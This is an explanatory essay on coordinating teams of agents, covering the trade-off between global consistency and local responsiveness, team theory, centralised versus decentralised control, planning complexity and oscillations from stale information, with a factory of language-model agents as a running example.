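# Global consistency and local responsiveness in the coordination of multi-agent systems

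## What do global consistency and local responsiveness mean in a team of agents?

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, or agents, that act in one environment. The definition in *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is broad enough to cover people, robots, satellites, language models and even the single fingers of a robot hand. The system is cooperative when its agents share one goal. Such a team needs both global consistency and local responsiveness. Global consistency means that the agents' actions fit together, rest on compatible views of the situation and stay within limits that apply to the whole team. Local responsiveness means that each agent acts quickly and well on conditions it can observe itself. The two conflict whenever checking an action against the rest of the team takes time or requires information that the acting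 agent does not have.

For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, simulated a factory with twelve work cells in five areas. Language-model agents run it, with one for the whole factory, one for each area and one for each cell. Every job must pass through a fixed sequence of operations. Moving a job between cells takes time, each cell can hold only a limited number of incoming jobs, and a machine may need a new setup before it can take a different kind of work. All the cells share one energy budget.

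Suppose a machine in one cell breaks down. The cell's agent finds out first, and its quickest remedy is to send its waiting jobs to a neighbouring cell. But those jobs take up the neighbour's incoming space, and once that space is full, work further back has to stop. The neighbour may also need a new setup, and it will use energy that the other cells then cannot use. A breach of the budget may not show up straight away, as Wang and colleagues point out, because the effects travel through the queues.

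The cell's agent could instead report the failure and wait for the plant agent, which can consider the whole factory. But the plant agent works from summaries. In a sample message that Wang and colleagues print, it gets three figures for each area it can choose (active jobs, backlog and energy use) and a few totals for the plant, including the number of machines that are down. From such a message, the plant agent couldn't tell which machine is broken or which waiting jobs are due first.

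### What an agent can see, and what messages can add

Partial observability is the usual name for the condition in which no agent sees everything. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) formalises it for teams of AI agents by borrowing from a standard model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The world has a global state at each moment, and each agent receives a local observation of it. The agent chooses its next action using only its own history of observations and actions.

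*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an exact condition for when an agent can always act validly on what it observes. A rule that always picks a valid action exists if and only if, for every observation the agent might make, all the states that could lie behind that observation have at least one valid action in common. Suppose the cell's agent cannot see the plant's energy total. It should send the jobs on at once if there is energy to spare, and hold them if the budget is nearly gone. The two situations look the same from inside the cell, so any fixed rule is wrong in one of them. If k states look alike and no two of them share a valid action, the best random rule succeeds with probability 1/k.

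Heng tested this on 40 tasks in which three teams committed, reverted and re-applied changes to one shared setting. A language model solved all 40 when it could see the last event. With that event hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, not significantly better than the one-in-three rate expected from guessing. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes did not help, but adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40.

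Communication is the passing of information between agents, either by sending messages or by changing something in the environment that others will notice. Heng's proof also shows that agents that only talk among themselves learn nothing that was not already in their combined observations. A message from the cell's agent to the plant agent is useful because the cell's agent has seen the failure and the plant agent has the energy figures. Durfee, Lesser and Corkill note in *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving* that messages use limited channel capacity and that it takes computing to package information at one end and absorb it at the other.

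Coordination is a broader term than communication. Sun and colleagues build on a definition from the organisational literature, "managing dependencies between activities". Jennings, in *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, describes it from the agent's side, as reasoning about one's own actions and the likely actions of others so that the group acts coherently. Coordination in this sense is an attempt that can fail. In one of Jennings's examples, a robot sees another heading for exit 2 and so chooses exit 1, but the other robot is only going to pick something up near exit 2 and also means to leave by exit 1. The first robot has coordinated, but the two still get in each other's way. People can also act alike without coordinating, as when everyone in a park runs to the same tree in a downpour.

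### Coupling

Coordination matters mainly because of coupling, which is how strongly the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) proves a result for systems that take each value from the component that owns it. When every component satisfies its own constraints, the combined result is guaranteed to satisfy the system's constraints if and only if those require nothing beyond the components' constraints combined. An energy budget for the whole plant breaks this condition because it isn't part of any cell's own constraints.

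Weak coupling is still manageable, and *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) quantifies how weak it has to be. Each agent looks after one region, and each region has a score, where lower is better. Suppose an action in one region can change the score of any other region by at most ε. If the action lowers its own region's score by δ, and δ > (n − 1)ε, then the total score over n regions falls by at least δ − (n − 1)ε.

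Suppose a quick rerouting saves the plant's broken cell ten minutes of delay. If it delays each of the other eleven cells by at most half a minute, the plant saves at least four and a half minutes overall, and the cell's agent can safely reroute without asking. If it could delay each of them by a whole minute, the total delay could reach eleven minutes, so the plant is no longer guaranteed to come out ahead.

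Jennings notes that a dependency through a shared resource disappears if there is enough of the resource, while a dependency between goals does not. A big enough energy budget would remove one link between the cells, but a job would still have to visit them in a set order.

### Three senses of consistency

The word "consistency" covers several different things here, and a team can have one of them without the others.

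*Compatible actions* do not block or undo one another. If machines in two cells fail at about the same time, each cell might send a job to the last free space in the same neighbouring cell. These moves are incompatible, although either would have worked alone.

*Matching views* are beliefs about the situation that agree and are up to date. Durfee and colleagues make it a basic requirement that the parts of a solution be mutually consistent, even where no single agent holds the whole solution. Checking the views two at a time is not always enough. Heng describes three agents, for design, fabrication and cost, that record the length of the same beam in three different units. If one conversion divides by 25 instead of 25.4, each conversion looks plausible on its own, but a 1-metre beam becomes 1.016 metres after its length is converted through all three units and back to metres. Views can also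 become outdated. The cost agent may have priced version 3 of the beam when the design agent has already moved on to version 4, and an area agent may still list a machine as available minutes after it has failed.

*Respect for team-wide limits* means that the agents' combined actions stay within a bound that applies to the whole team. Heng's experiment suggests that agents can have matching views of the total and still exceed the limit. A team of three language-model agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) had 20 command runs to share, and it exceeded that limit in all five trials. When the running total was displayed, it still did so in four out of five. The team stayed within the limit only when the software around the agents kept the count and blocked the twenty-first run. Five trials of one task is a small sample, but Heng's explanation is general: each run was justified when an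 agent made it, and no agent was in charge of the limit.

### What counts as responsive

Local responsiveness depends partly on speed, which in the plant is the time between the breakdown and when the waiting jobs start to move again. It also depends on how well the response fits the local situation, because the cell's agent may be right about that situation when everyone else is wrong. Durfee and colleagues warn that a node in a sensor network should not necessarily discard important local information just because it conflicts with the network's preferred interpretation, since "the network might be wrong". An agent that always adopts the team's view is therefore less responsive, even if it does so instantly, and the team may lose the evidence that would have corrected that view.

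The same paper lists what a designer might want from a network (speed, few messages, reliability when parts fail, a good solution, and responsiveness to unexpected events) and concludes that maximizing any one of these rules out doing well on the rest. It recommends an acceptable balance.

### Who makes the decision

Much of the dispute over design is about who should make each decision. A coordinator is an agent or program that assigns work to the others and combines their results; many papers call it an orchestrator. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) describes the version that OpenAI and Anthropic now ship, in which a lead agent creates subagents, gives each one part of a task and combines their results. In decentralised coordination, agents make the shared decisions themselves, using local information and messages to one another. Wang and colleagues ran their plant under four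 schemes, and none was best on every measure.

In *centralised coordination*, one coordinator makes the decisions that affect more than one agent. When the machine fails, the plant agent picks a new cell for each waiting job, and the cell cannot refuse.

In *hierarchical coordination*, decisions pass down through fixed levels and problems pass back up. In a factory, for example, a plant agent picks an area and the area agent picks a cell. If that cell cannot do the work, the area agent must report the failure to the plant agent before the job can go elsewhere.

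In *heterarchical coordination*, agents of equal standing decide who does what by bidding or negotiating. The other cells bid for the broken cell's jobs, and a cell may turn a job down.

*Holonic coordination* keeps a hierarchy, but lower units may refuse or rearrange work within limits before asking the level above. The broken cell rejects its jobs, the area agent tries the other cells in its area, and the plant agent steps in only if none of them can take the jobs.

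### Where the problem has come up

Distributed artificial intelligence, the branch of AI concerned with networks of cooperating problem-solvers, treated this problem as its central difficulty well before language models existed. *Coherent Cooperation Among Communicating Problem Solvers* deals with the hardest case, where each agent has a limited view, communication is limited and there is no controller. Jennings gives three reasons why agents need to coordinate: their actions depend on one another, the group has overall constraints to meet (such as a building team's £250,000 budget), and no individual has the skill, resources or information to do everything. Decker (1995) reported in *Environment Centered Analysis and Design of Coordination Mechanisms* that many researchers had found no single mechanism that was best for all environments.

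Engineers who design factory control systems also met this problem. According to *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control*, the breadth, quantity and timeliness of the information that a control hierarchy needs limit what it can do. Heterarchical control avoids those limits but gives up optimal loading of the machines and clean central records. Holonic control in manufacturing draws on an idea that the writer Arthur Koestler developed for living organisms and social organisations.

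Control engineers have studied matching views in groups of vehicles. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *An Overview of Recent Progress in the Study of Distributed Multi-agent Coordination*, set out the standard rule, dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ). Each vehicle i keeps shifting its own value x towards those of the neighbours it can hear, and the weight aᵢⱼ is zero for any it cannot. There is no central station. If the links are fixed, the group reaches agreement as long as at least one vehicle's information can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Cao and colleagues write that this work was "perhaps first motivated" by distributed computing, management science and statistical physics. Heng credits two pieces of work on forms of this problem in computer systems: proofs in distributed computing that a machine cannot act on a difference it cannot detect, and a database technique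 that lets work go ahead, then checks that the data it read is still current before making it final.

Management research has the closest match in vocabulary. Christopher Bartlett and Sumantra Ghoshal's *Managing Across Borders*, a two-part article in MIT Sloan Management Review that began in 1987, draws on discussions with more than 250 managers in nine multinational companies. It weighs the gains from worldwide integration against those from responding to each national market. The second part gives an example of failure on each side. The Japanese company Kao launched a technically superior shampoo in Thailand with the packaging, pricing and positioning it had worked out for Japan, and sales were slow to grow. Unilever let its national companies act independently, and in the 1970s they developed thirteen different formulations of a new detergent, none as good as the one Procter & Gamble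 had developed centrally.

Bartlett and Ghoshal trace the idea to a 1967 study of organisations by Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch, and credit C. K. Prahalad's 1976 dissertation with first applying it to multinationals. Later writers tend to cite Prahalad and Yves Doz's *The Multinational Mission* (1987) and Bartlett and Ghoshal's *Managing Across Borders* (1989). Santos (2012) draws on both books for a chart with global integration on one axis and national responsiveness on the other, so that a company can score high on both. The managers Bartlett and Ghoshal met had mostly treated integration and responsiveness as a choice, which Bartlett and Ghoshal considered a mistake. At Unilever, detergents needed more integration than packaged foods and more local variation than chemicals.

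In May 2026 Wang and colleagues used almost the same words for teams of AI agents, describing an "inherent tension between *global consistency* and *local responsiveness*". Their references include work on manufacturing control but none of this management research, so the similar wording is not evidence that one field borrowed from the other. Durfee and colleagues do draw a parallel with studies of human organisations, comparing their acceptable balance to "satisficing", James March and Herbert Simon's term for settling on a good enough solution.

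The teams now vary enormously in size. The products that Vals AI tested consist of one lead agent and the few helpers it chooses to create. At the other extreme, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a solution to a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years, along with a formal version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI says 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

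## When is a central decision better, and why does its advantage fade as the team grows?

A central decision is better when the agents' work is closely linked and the coordinator knows enough about what each agent faces. Knowing enough gets harder as the team grows, because one coordinator has to read, decide and reply for every agent.

Economists worked out the basic trade-off in team theory, which Jacob Marschak began in the 1950s and developed with Roy Radner. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different choices and may act on different information. In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Arrow (1982) writes that Marschak wanted to account for the cost of information. If information cost nothing to move, Arrow points out, there would be no reason not to send all of it to one place and work out the best plan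 there. Team theory instead assumes that each member learns only some of the facts, and looks for the set of rules, one per member and fixed in advance, that gives the best average result.

### A team of two

The model below is an illustration in the tradition of Marschak and Radner's 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. Each of two agents sees a condition of its own, t₁ or t₂, a number that stands for the action that would suit it best if it worked alone. The two conditions are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Agent 1 picks an action a₁, agent 2 picks a₂, and the team loses

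(a₁ − t₁)² + (a₂ − t₂)² + k(a₁ − a₂)².

In the factory, t₁ and t₂ might be the speeds, relative to normal, that suit the machines in two neighbouring cells. The first two terms are the cost of running the machines at the wrong speed. The third is the cost of a mismatch, since jobs pile up between the cells when one runs faster than the other. The number k is the coupling.

Suppose first that a centre sees both conditions and sets both actions. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to each action is zero, which gives a₁ − t₁ + k(a₁ − a₂) = 0 and a₂ − t₂ − k(a₁ − a₂) = 0. Adding these equations gives a₁ + a₂ = t₁ + t₂, and subtracting them gives a₁ − a₂ = (t₁ − t₂)/(1 + 2k). So the centre keeps the average speed that suits the machines but shrinks the difference between their speeds. The remaining loss is k(t₁ − t₂)²/(1 + 2k). Since (t₁ − t₂)² is 2 on average, the expected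 loss is 2k/(1 + 2k).

Now suppose each agent sees only its own condition and the agents exchange no messages. Agent 1 cannot tell which way agent 2 will lean, and a₂ is 0 on average, so agent 1's best rule is to lean only part of the way towards its own condition, with a₁ = t₁/(1 + k). If both agents do this, the expected loss is 2k/(1 + k).

For example, let k be 1 and let each condition be +1 or −1 with equal probability. If both are +1, the centre sets both actions to 1 and loses nothing. The separate agents each choose ½, in case the other's condition is −1, for a total loss of ½. If the conditions differ, the centre picks ⅓ and −⅓ and loses 1⅓, while the separate agents pick ½ and −½ and lose 1½. On average, the centre loses ⅔ and the separate agents lose 1. Most of the centre's advantage comes from rounds in which the conditions match but the separate agents can't know it.

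A central decision has a small advantage when coupling is weak. At k = 0.25, the fully informed centre loses 0.33 and the separate agents lose 0.40. At k = 4, the losses are 0.89 and 1.60.

### How good the reports have to be

A real centre depends on reports. Suppose they let it account for a share r of the variance in each condition. It coordinates the part that it knows about, which costs 2rk/(1 + 2k), and it can do nothing about the rest, which costs 2(1 − r). Its total loss is 2(1 − r) + 2rk/(1 + 2k), and this is less than the separate agents' loss when

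r > (1 + 2k)/(1 + k)².

By the same condition, the centre can miss a share of up to (k/(1 + k))² of what the agents see before local decisions become better. This share is close to zero when coupling is weak. In the example with conditions of +1 and −1, a report with a chance p of being wrong captures a share of (1 − 2p)². The table gives the break-even points.

| Coupling k | Loss, fully informed centre | Loss, separate agents | Share r at which the centre breaks even | Error rate at which it breaks even |
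|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1 report in 100 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 report in 15 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.60 | 0.36 | 1 report in 5 |

Reports also go out of date. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, extend Marschak and Radner's analysis to agents that can have either a fresh view of their own surroundings or an older view of everything. They assume that the best estimate of the present from an old reading is that reading multiplied by e^(−τ/T), where τ is its age and T, the coherence time, measures how slowly conditions change. A complete report of age τ then keeps a share r = e^(−2τ/T) of its value. In the two-agent model with a T of ten minutes, a central decision is better than letting each agent act on what it sees only if the centre acts within about 12 seconds at k = 0.25, 86 seconds at k = 1 and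 five minutes at k = 4.

In Moeller and Krishnamachari's comparison, each agent uses either the fresh view or the wide one. They note that an agent with both can't do worse, since it can always ignore the extra information. In the two-agent model, the centre can set a target for each agent from the reports, and each agent can then move 1/(1 + k) of the way towards whatever its report missed. At k = 1 and r = 0.75, this combination loses 0.75, compared with 1 for either the centre alone or the separate agents, and 0.67 for a fully informed centre. As coupling grows, each agent adjusts for less of what its report missed, from half at k = 1 to a fifth at k = 4.

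### When agents favour their own part

So far both agents have wanted the same thing, and a report could be wrong only because of error or delay. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, study a company with two divisions whose managers have a reason to exaggerate. Each manager knows only the conditions in their own division. A division loses profit when its decision doesn't fit its conditions and when the two divisions' decisions differ. Summed over both divisions, these losses have the same form as those above, with k equal to twice the weight on coordination in each division's profit.

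The difference is that each manager gives a weight λ to their own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's. At λ = ½ they care equally about both, and at λ = 1 they ignore the other division. Under centralisation, the managers report to a headquarters that cares about total profit and makes both decisions. Under decentralisation, they talk to each other and each makes one decision. Messages don't themselves affect profits, and nobody can commit in advance to how they will use what they hear.

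Managers exaggerate in both arrangements. When headquarters decides, it pulls the two decisions closer together than either manager would like, so a manager whose market calls for a slightly bigger product has an incentive to report that it calls for a much bigger one. Headquarters knows this, so in equilibrium a report conveys only the range that a market condition falls in, and the ranges get wider the further the condition is from average.

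A strong need for coordination makes managers' reports to headquarters less informative, so it doesn't by itself settle the matter in favour of headquarters. The more coordination matters, the less weight headquarters gives to local conditions, and the more each manager exaggerates to influence the decision. The two managers' messages to each other become more informative, because each needs to know what the other will do. They listen to each other more and gain less by exaggerating. Reports to headquarters are always at least as informative as the managers' messages to each other, but the gap closes as coordination becomes more important.

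Alonso and colleagues find that centralisation performs better than decentralisation only when the need for coordination and the managers' bias, λ, are both large. If λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, decentralisation performs better however strong the need for coordination. It also performs better at any λ above ½ if that need is weak enough.

The difference between central and decentralised decisions is small, though. Scaled to the two-agent model at k = 4, Alonso and colleagues' formulas give a loss of 0.913 for decentralisation and 0.915 for centralisation when λ is 0.55. If the managers care only about their own divisions, decentralisation loses 1.10 and centralisation 1.02. Separate agents that share a goal but never communicate lose 1.60. In this range, whether the agents exchange information matters much more than who makes the final decision.

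Alonso and colleagues cite General Motors in the 1920s as an example. Its president, Alfred Sloan, left the division managers in charge of their own operations and set up committees where they could exchange information. The historian Alfred Chandler, by contrast, argued that a firm without a managerial hierarchy could not provide the coordination that modern business needed.

If λ is ½, nobody exaggerates and the two arrangements do equally well. So this argument against a centre doesn't apply to a team whose agents fully share a goal. It could apply where each agent is responsible for one part of the work, for example if the agent for one area of the factory is scored on that area's backlog.

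### What a growing team does to the coordinator

The calculation was easy for a centre with two agents, but the number of joint choices multiplies with each agent added. Ten agents with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰ joint choices, or about 9.8 million, and an eleventh agent raises that to 49 million. The coordinator has to consider combinations because the agents are coupled. If they didn't affect one another, it could choose for each of the ten in turn and would have only 50 options to consider.

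Few teams are so tightly coupled that every combination of choices matters. If the ten agents came in five separate pairs, the coordinator would have 25 joint choices per pair and 125 in all. But Sun and colleagues point out that influence can pass along a chain, so if agent C affects B and B affects A, settling an issue between A and B means involving C. Cells that pass jobs to one another are linked in this way, so a factory doesn't divide neatly into pairs. A coordinator can still compare a few plausible plans, but it may then miss the best one, which the formula for the fully informed centre assumes it will find.

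Requests also queue when each worker needs a decision every ten minutes, say, and the coordinator takes 30 seconds over each one. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and handling times vary at random around their average. The coordinator can handle two requests a minute and n workers send n/10, so the mean time from request to answer is 1/(2 − n/10) minutes. That is one minute with 10 workers and five minutes with 18. With 20, requests arrive as fast as the coordinator can handle them, and the queue has no stable length. Real workers stop sending requests while they wait, so the queue would not grow forever, but workers would spend more of their time idle as the team grew.

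Long before that point, the delay can cancel the whole benefit of deciding centrally. Moeller and Krishnamachari analyse n agents that draw on one shared resource. When the cost of joint overuse is as steep as each agent's own cost, a global view for two agents can, by their formula, be up to 0.14T old before fresh local views do better. The limit rises for very large teams, but never above 0.35T. A coordinator's delay has no such limit. If T is ten minutes and every decision rests on information as old as the mean response time, the coordinator in the example is worth having with 16 workers but not with 17, even though it still has spare capacity. This is a rough calculation, since real delays vary from one request to the next.

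Adding helpers to read and combine the reports shortens the wait, though each one helps less than the one before. Suppose it takes one step to combine two reports into one. A single reader needs 15 steps to combine 16 reports. Two readers working in parallel need 8 steps, four need 5 and eight need 4, because the readers' partial results must also be combined. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains organisations of AI agents with a chief-executive agent at the hub, traces this point to work by Radner in 1993. It also cites Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont, who in 1994 added a cost for each communication link and found that the efficient arrangement is often a hierarchy. When Avalon-M1's organisations have a time limit, they lose early on but win later, which the paper compares to a 1960 experiment in which groups of people arranged around one central member did worse at first and better later.

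### Squeezing reports into what one reader can take in

A coordinator can read only a limited amount, so each worker's share of that limit shrinks as the team grows. If the coordinator is a language model with room for 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of reports, ten workers can send 10,000 tokens each, but a thousand workers can send only 100 each.

The two-agent model shows how far reports to a centre can be compressed before central decisions lose their advantage. If a condition is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, a report that gives only "upper half" or "lower half" captures three quarters of the variance, which is exactly the break-even share at k = 1. At k = 0.25, the report has to identify one of five equal bands to break even. A heavily compressed report can therefore be good enough for tightly coupled work but useless for loosely coupled work, where the centre has less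 to offer.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, measured how much worse language models do when they have to pass facts to a coordinator. They built problems from legal, financial, medical and software documents, each with a minimal set of facts that together settle the answer. They first gave all the facts to one model, which represented a fully informed centre. Then they gave each fact to a different participant and let a coordinator question the participants one at a time before it decided. Across eight models and 12 document collections, the success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points on average. It fell by another 19.9 points when each participant had to find its fact in a document, for example a payment of $5,012 in an excerpt about payroll tax.

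So in these tests, a team lost nearly as much by failing to find the relevant facts as by failing to pass them on and use them. The coordinator's questions contributed to these losses. On the finance problems, letting participants speak in a fixed order worked better than letting the coordinator choose whom to ask, and the gap grew when one participant held nearly all the facts. Broadening the coordinator's questions narrowed the gap. A coordinator that doesn't know what its workers have seen may not know what to ask.

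The comparison somewhat favors the single model, because it received a short list of exactly the facts that mattered, and Park and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once from such a list. A real coordinator has no such list. Some of the loss is also avoidable. When Park and colleagues trained the models with a reward for the final decision alone, the decisions improved, and the coordinator learned a short routine of questions that covered everyone.

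### Failures, and what still needs a centre

A coordinator is also a single point of failure. Suppose the coordinator and each of ten workers are down 1% of the time. A worker's failure stops a tenth of the work, while the coordinator's failure stops everything that needs a decision. On average, the coordinator's downtime loses no more work than the workers' combined downtime, but the loss comes all at once, and no other agent is left to take over the urgent jobs.

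Cao and colleagues similarly argue that central control of vehicle groups depends on a station powerful enough to run the whole group, which is often unrealistic because of short radio ranges, narrow bandwidth and the size of the group. But they add that distributed control is far more complex in structure and organisation.

Some decisions are still worth making centrally in a very large team. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) considers a resource manager who divides a common resource among many processes, each with its own manager who makes a local decision. It compares an arrangement in which only the resource manager has full information with one in which everybody does. Arrow and Radner show that in a large team the extra communication among process managers adds almost nothing to average output per process. With many independent processes, the good and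 bad news nearly cancels out, so other managers' news hardly changes what any one of them should do.

This result supports a coordinator that manages only the shared limit. But the result depends on the processes being independent, because a power cut that hits every cell at once would not average out. It also assumes that the resource manager receives full information, which is difficult in a large team.

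### Why planning for separate agents is so hard

Even when agents decide for themselves, someone has to work out rules for them that fit together. This would be much easier if communication were free, instant and complete. Every agent would then have the same combined observations, so a planner could treat the team as one agent whose action is a list of everyone's actions. The list would still grow with the team, but the planner would face a familiar single-agent problem.

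The main result for teams without such communication is in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002). Each agent sees only its own observations, and the team acts for a fixed number of steps, fewer than the number of possible states of the world. Deciding whether some set of plans, one per agent, earns the team at least a target reward is NEXP-complete for two or more agents.

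NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in exponential time, which may multiply with each small increase in the size of the problem. A NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. It has been proven that no method can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time, the usual standard for a manageable problem. If a widely believed conjecture is also true, some cases take even longer than exponential time. Planning for one agent with a full view is far easier and can be done in polynomial time. Planning for one agent with a partial view is between the two in difficulty.

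The difficulty comes from having several agents, each with a partial view. A single agent that can't see everything can still summarize its whole history as one estimate of how likely each state is, and plan from that. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that separate agents generally have no such single estimate to share. Each agent has to allow for everything the others might have seen, because that determines what they will do.

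Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a puzzle in which a huge square board must be covered with tiles, and only certain types may lie next to each other. Each agent privately receives one position on the board and names a tile for it. The team avoids a penalty only if the two answers could belong to one correct tiling. If both agents knew both positions, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit. Since neither knows the other's position, they can be sure of success only if they have agreed on a correct tiling of the entire board beforehand. A short problem statement can specify an enormous board, so the plan can be exponentially larger than the statement.

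Occasional communication helps less than one might hope. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier method for agents that share everything they know every K steps. The number of situations the method must consider grows doubly exponentially with K, so each extra step between updates makes planning much harder.

These are worst-case results, and many teams have easier problems. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem drops to NP-complete, a lower class in which a computer can check an answer quickly, if each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world, no agent's observations depend on the others, and the agents together see everything. If such agents also share a single goal state and every action has the same cost, planning takes only polynomial time. Even one-off decisions can be hard. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* reports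 a proof by John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans that the general one-step team problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. It also describes Radner's early result that simple linear rules are optimal for teams with squared losses and normally distributed information. The two-agent model above also has a simple linear solution, in which each agent multiplies what it sees by 1/(1 + k).

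Carrying out a decentralised plan takes little computation, even if the plan was hard to find. For example, if an agent sees one of two signals before each step after the first, chooses between two actions and acts five times, its plan is a table with 31 entries, one for each sequence of signals it might have seen. There are 2³¹ such tables, about two billion, so a planner for two of these agents has about 4.6 billion billion pairs to choose from. Once the planner has picked a pair, each agent looks up five entries and sends no messages.

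Arrow's 1982 example shows how short a good rule can be. Several managers each hold a supply of one resource, and making one unit of a joint product takes one unit of each resource. Anything a manager holds back has another, less valuable use. If the managers knew all the supplies, each would contribute an amount equal to the smallest. When each manager knows only their own supply, Arrow shows that the best rule is for everyone to contribute what they have, up to a common ceiling. With two managers, supplies equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, and a held-back unit worth a quarter of a unit of the product, the best ceiling is 50. Without any messages between managers, this rule captures five eighths of the extra value that complete information would bring. If the managers send the centre rough reports of their supplies, the centre can calculate a better ceiling each time and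 send back that one number.

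## How does free interaction among agents turn into coordination noise?

Agents that decide for themselves do not have to wait for a coordinator, but they can interfere with one another. Coordination noise is activity that arises from their interaction but does not advance the task. It takes six main forms: reactions to outdated information, simultaneous edits, repeated work, work begun before its inputs exist, needless messages, and negotiation that makes no progress. Engineers also use "noise" for errors in what agents observe, but coordination noise can arise even if every agent observes its surroundings perfectly. *On the coordination efficiency of strategic multi-agent robotic teams* (Vasconcelos and Touri, 2023) proves an upper limit on how well a robot team can coordinate for a given amount of observation error.

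### Reacting to old news

Suppose 100 agents share two identical machines, A and B. In each period, every agent learns how many agents used each machine in the previous period, and may then switch. If 60 used A and 40 used B, any one agent on A would benefit from moving to B. But if all 60 move, B has 100 agents and A has none, and in the next period all 100 move to A. As long as the agents keep responding this way, each machine's load swings between 0 and 100, and one machine is idle in every period.

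The swings shrink if only a tenth of the agents on the busier machine move each time. The average load on A then falls from 60 to 54 and then to 48.6. B is now busier, so a tenth of its agents move to A, raising A's average load to 53.7. It then falls to 48.4, and eventually alternates between 52.6 and 47.4.

The caution that damps the noise also slows the team's response when something really changes. If A breaks down and a tenth of its remaining agents leave each period, 35% of them are still there after ten periods. In general, if a share m of the agents on the busier machine moves each period, the higher load ends up at 100/(2 − m), and a share (1 − m)ᵗ of the agents is still at a broken machine after t periods.

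| Share that moves each period | Loads end up alternating between | Still at a broken machine after 3 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 and 47 | 73% | 35% |
| 25% | 57 and 43 | 42% | 6% |
| 50% | 67 and 33 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 100 and 0 | 0% | 0% |

Older information makes the swings bigger. If the figures are five periods old and a tenth of the agents move, the loads alternate between about 68 and 32, because agents keep arriving at a machine for four more periods after it becomes the busier one.

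The agents could avoid part of this trade-off by responding differently to breakdowns and crowds. An agent could leave at once if it sees its own machine stop, and otherwise move only one time in ten. This works only if the agent can tell a breakdown from a crowd, which it can't do if all it sees is a long queue.

Hogg and Huberman (1991), in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, studied a more general version of this problem. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, set out the model for two resources. If f is the fraction of agents using the first resource, then

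df/dt = −α(f − ρ).

Here α is the rate at which agents reconsider their choice, corresponding to the tenth in the example. ρ is the probability that an agent will prefer the first resource when it reconsiders. It depends on each resource's payoff some time ago, plus a random error in the agent's estimate. Without delay or error, the agents settle into a split where both resources give the same payoff. Larger errors push the split towards half and half. Delay can cause lasting swings and even chaos, where the loads never settle into a repeating pattern.

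Hogg and Huberman's remedy is to let agents switch between different ways of using the information, and to let the methods that perform best spread. In one calculation from Youssefmir and Huberman, agents choose among 100 methods, which use information between 5 and 45 time units old. At the start, 99% of the agents use the freshest information and the loads are chaotic, but the loads settle as agents spread out over the methods.

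The loads in this example settle because the agents stop reacting to the same figure at the same moment. No agent gets better information, and some give up fresh figures for stale ones. Hogg and Huberman also worked out the minimum diversity a system needs to stay stable.

Stability is temporary, though, because once the loads are steady, every method works equally well and nothing keeps the mix of methods fixed. Youssefmir and Huberman found that the mix drifts at random until too many agents react alike, and the swings return in a burst. In simulations with 2,000 agents, when agents switched methods twenty times as often, the bursts ended sooner but were more frequent.

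*Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) describes the same kind of swing among peers when status information arrives late. Its remedies involve selective misinformation, which can help even a team with a shared goal, because members who all believe the same outdated figure can do worse than members who disagree.

### Copies of one model

Teams of language-model agents often consist of copies of one model, so they are likely to react alike. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. The players compete, but cooperating agents that spread themselves over two machines also need to choose differently from one another.

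The groups had 11 players, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro player had a small, noisy advantage. When there were two or three Pro players, they had no advantage, and when there were six, they did worse than the Flash-Lite players.

Chong and colleagues' model explains how this can happen. Suppose each weaker player picks the popular side 60% of the time, and each stronger player picks the other side 80% of the time. On average, each weaker player then pulls towards the popular side with a strength of 0.2, and each stronger player pulls the other way with a strength of 0.6. The pulls cancel when a quarter of the players are strong. Above that share, the side the strong players favour becomes the crowded one. The pilot supports the claim that Pro was reading the crowd less strongly than the claim that its copies moved together, because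 a control in which the copies shared a rule that ignored the crowd gave the same reversal.

Randomness can help the copies spread out, but only if they use enough of it. In the example, when half the players are strong, each has to leave at least two thirds of its choices to a coin toss. Chong and colleagues gave every player a private random number to use if it wished each round, but few choices followed the number, and the Pro players' advantage did not return.

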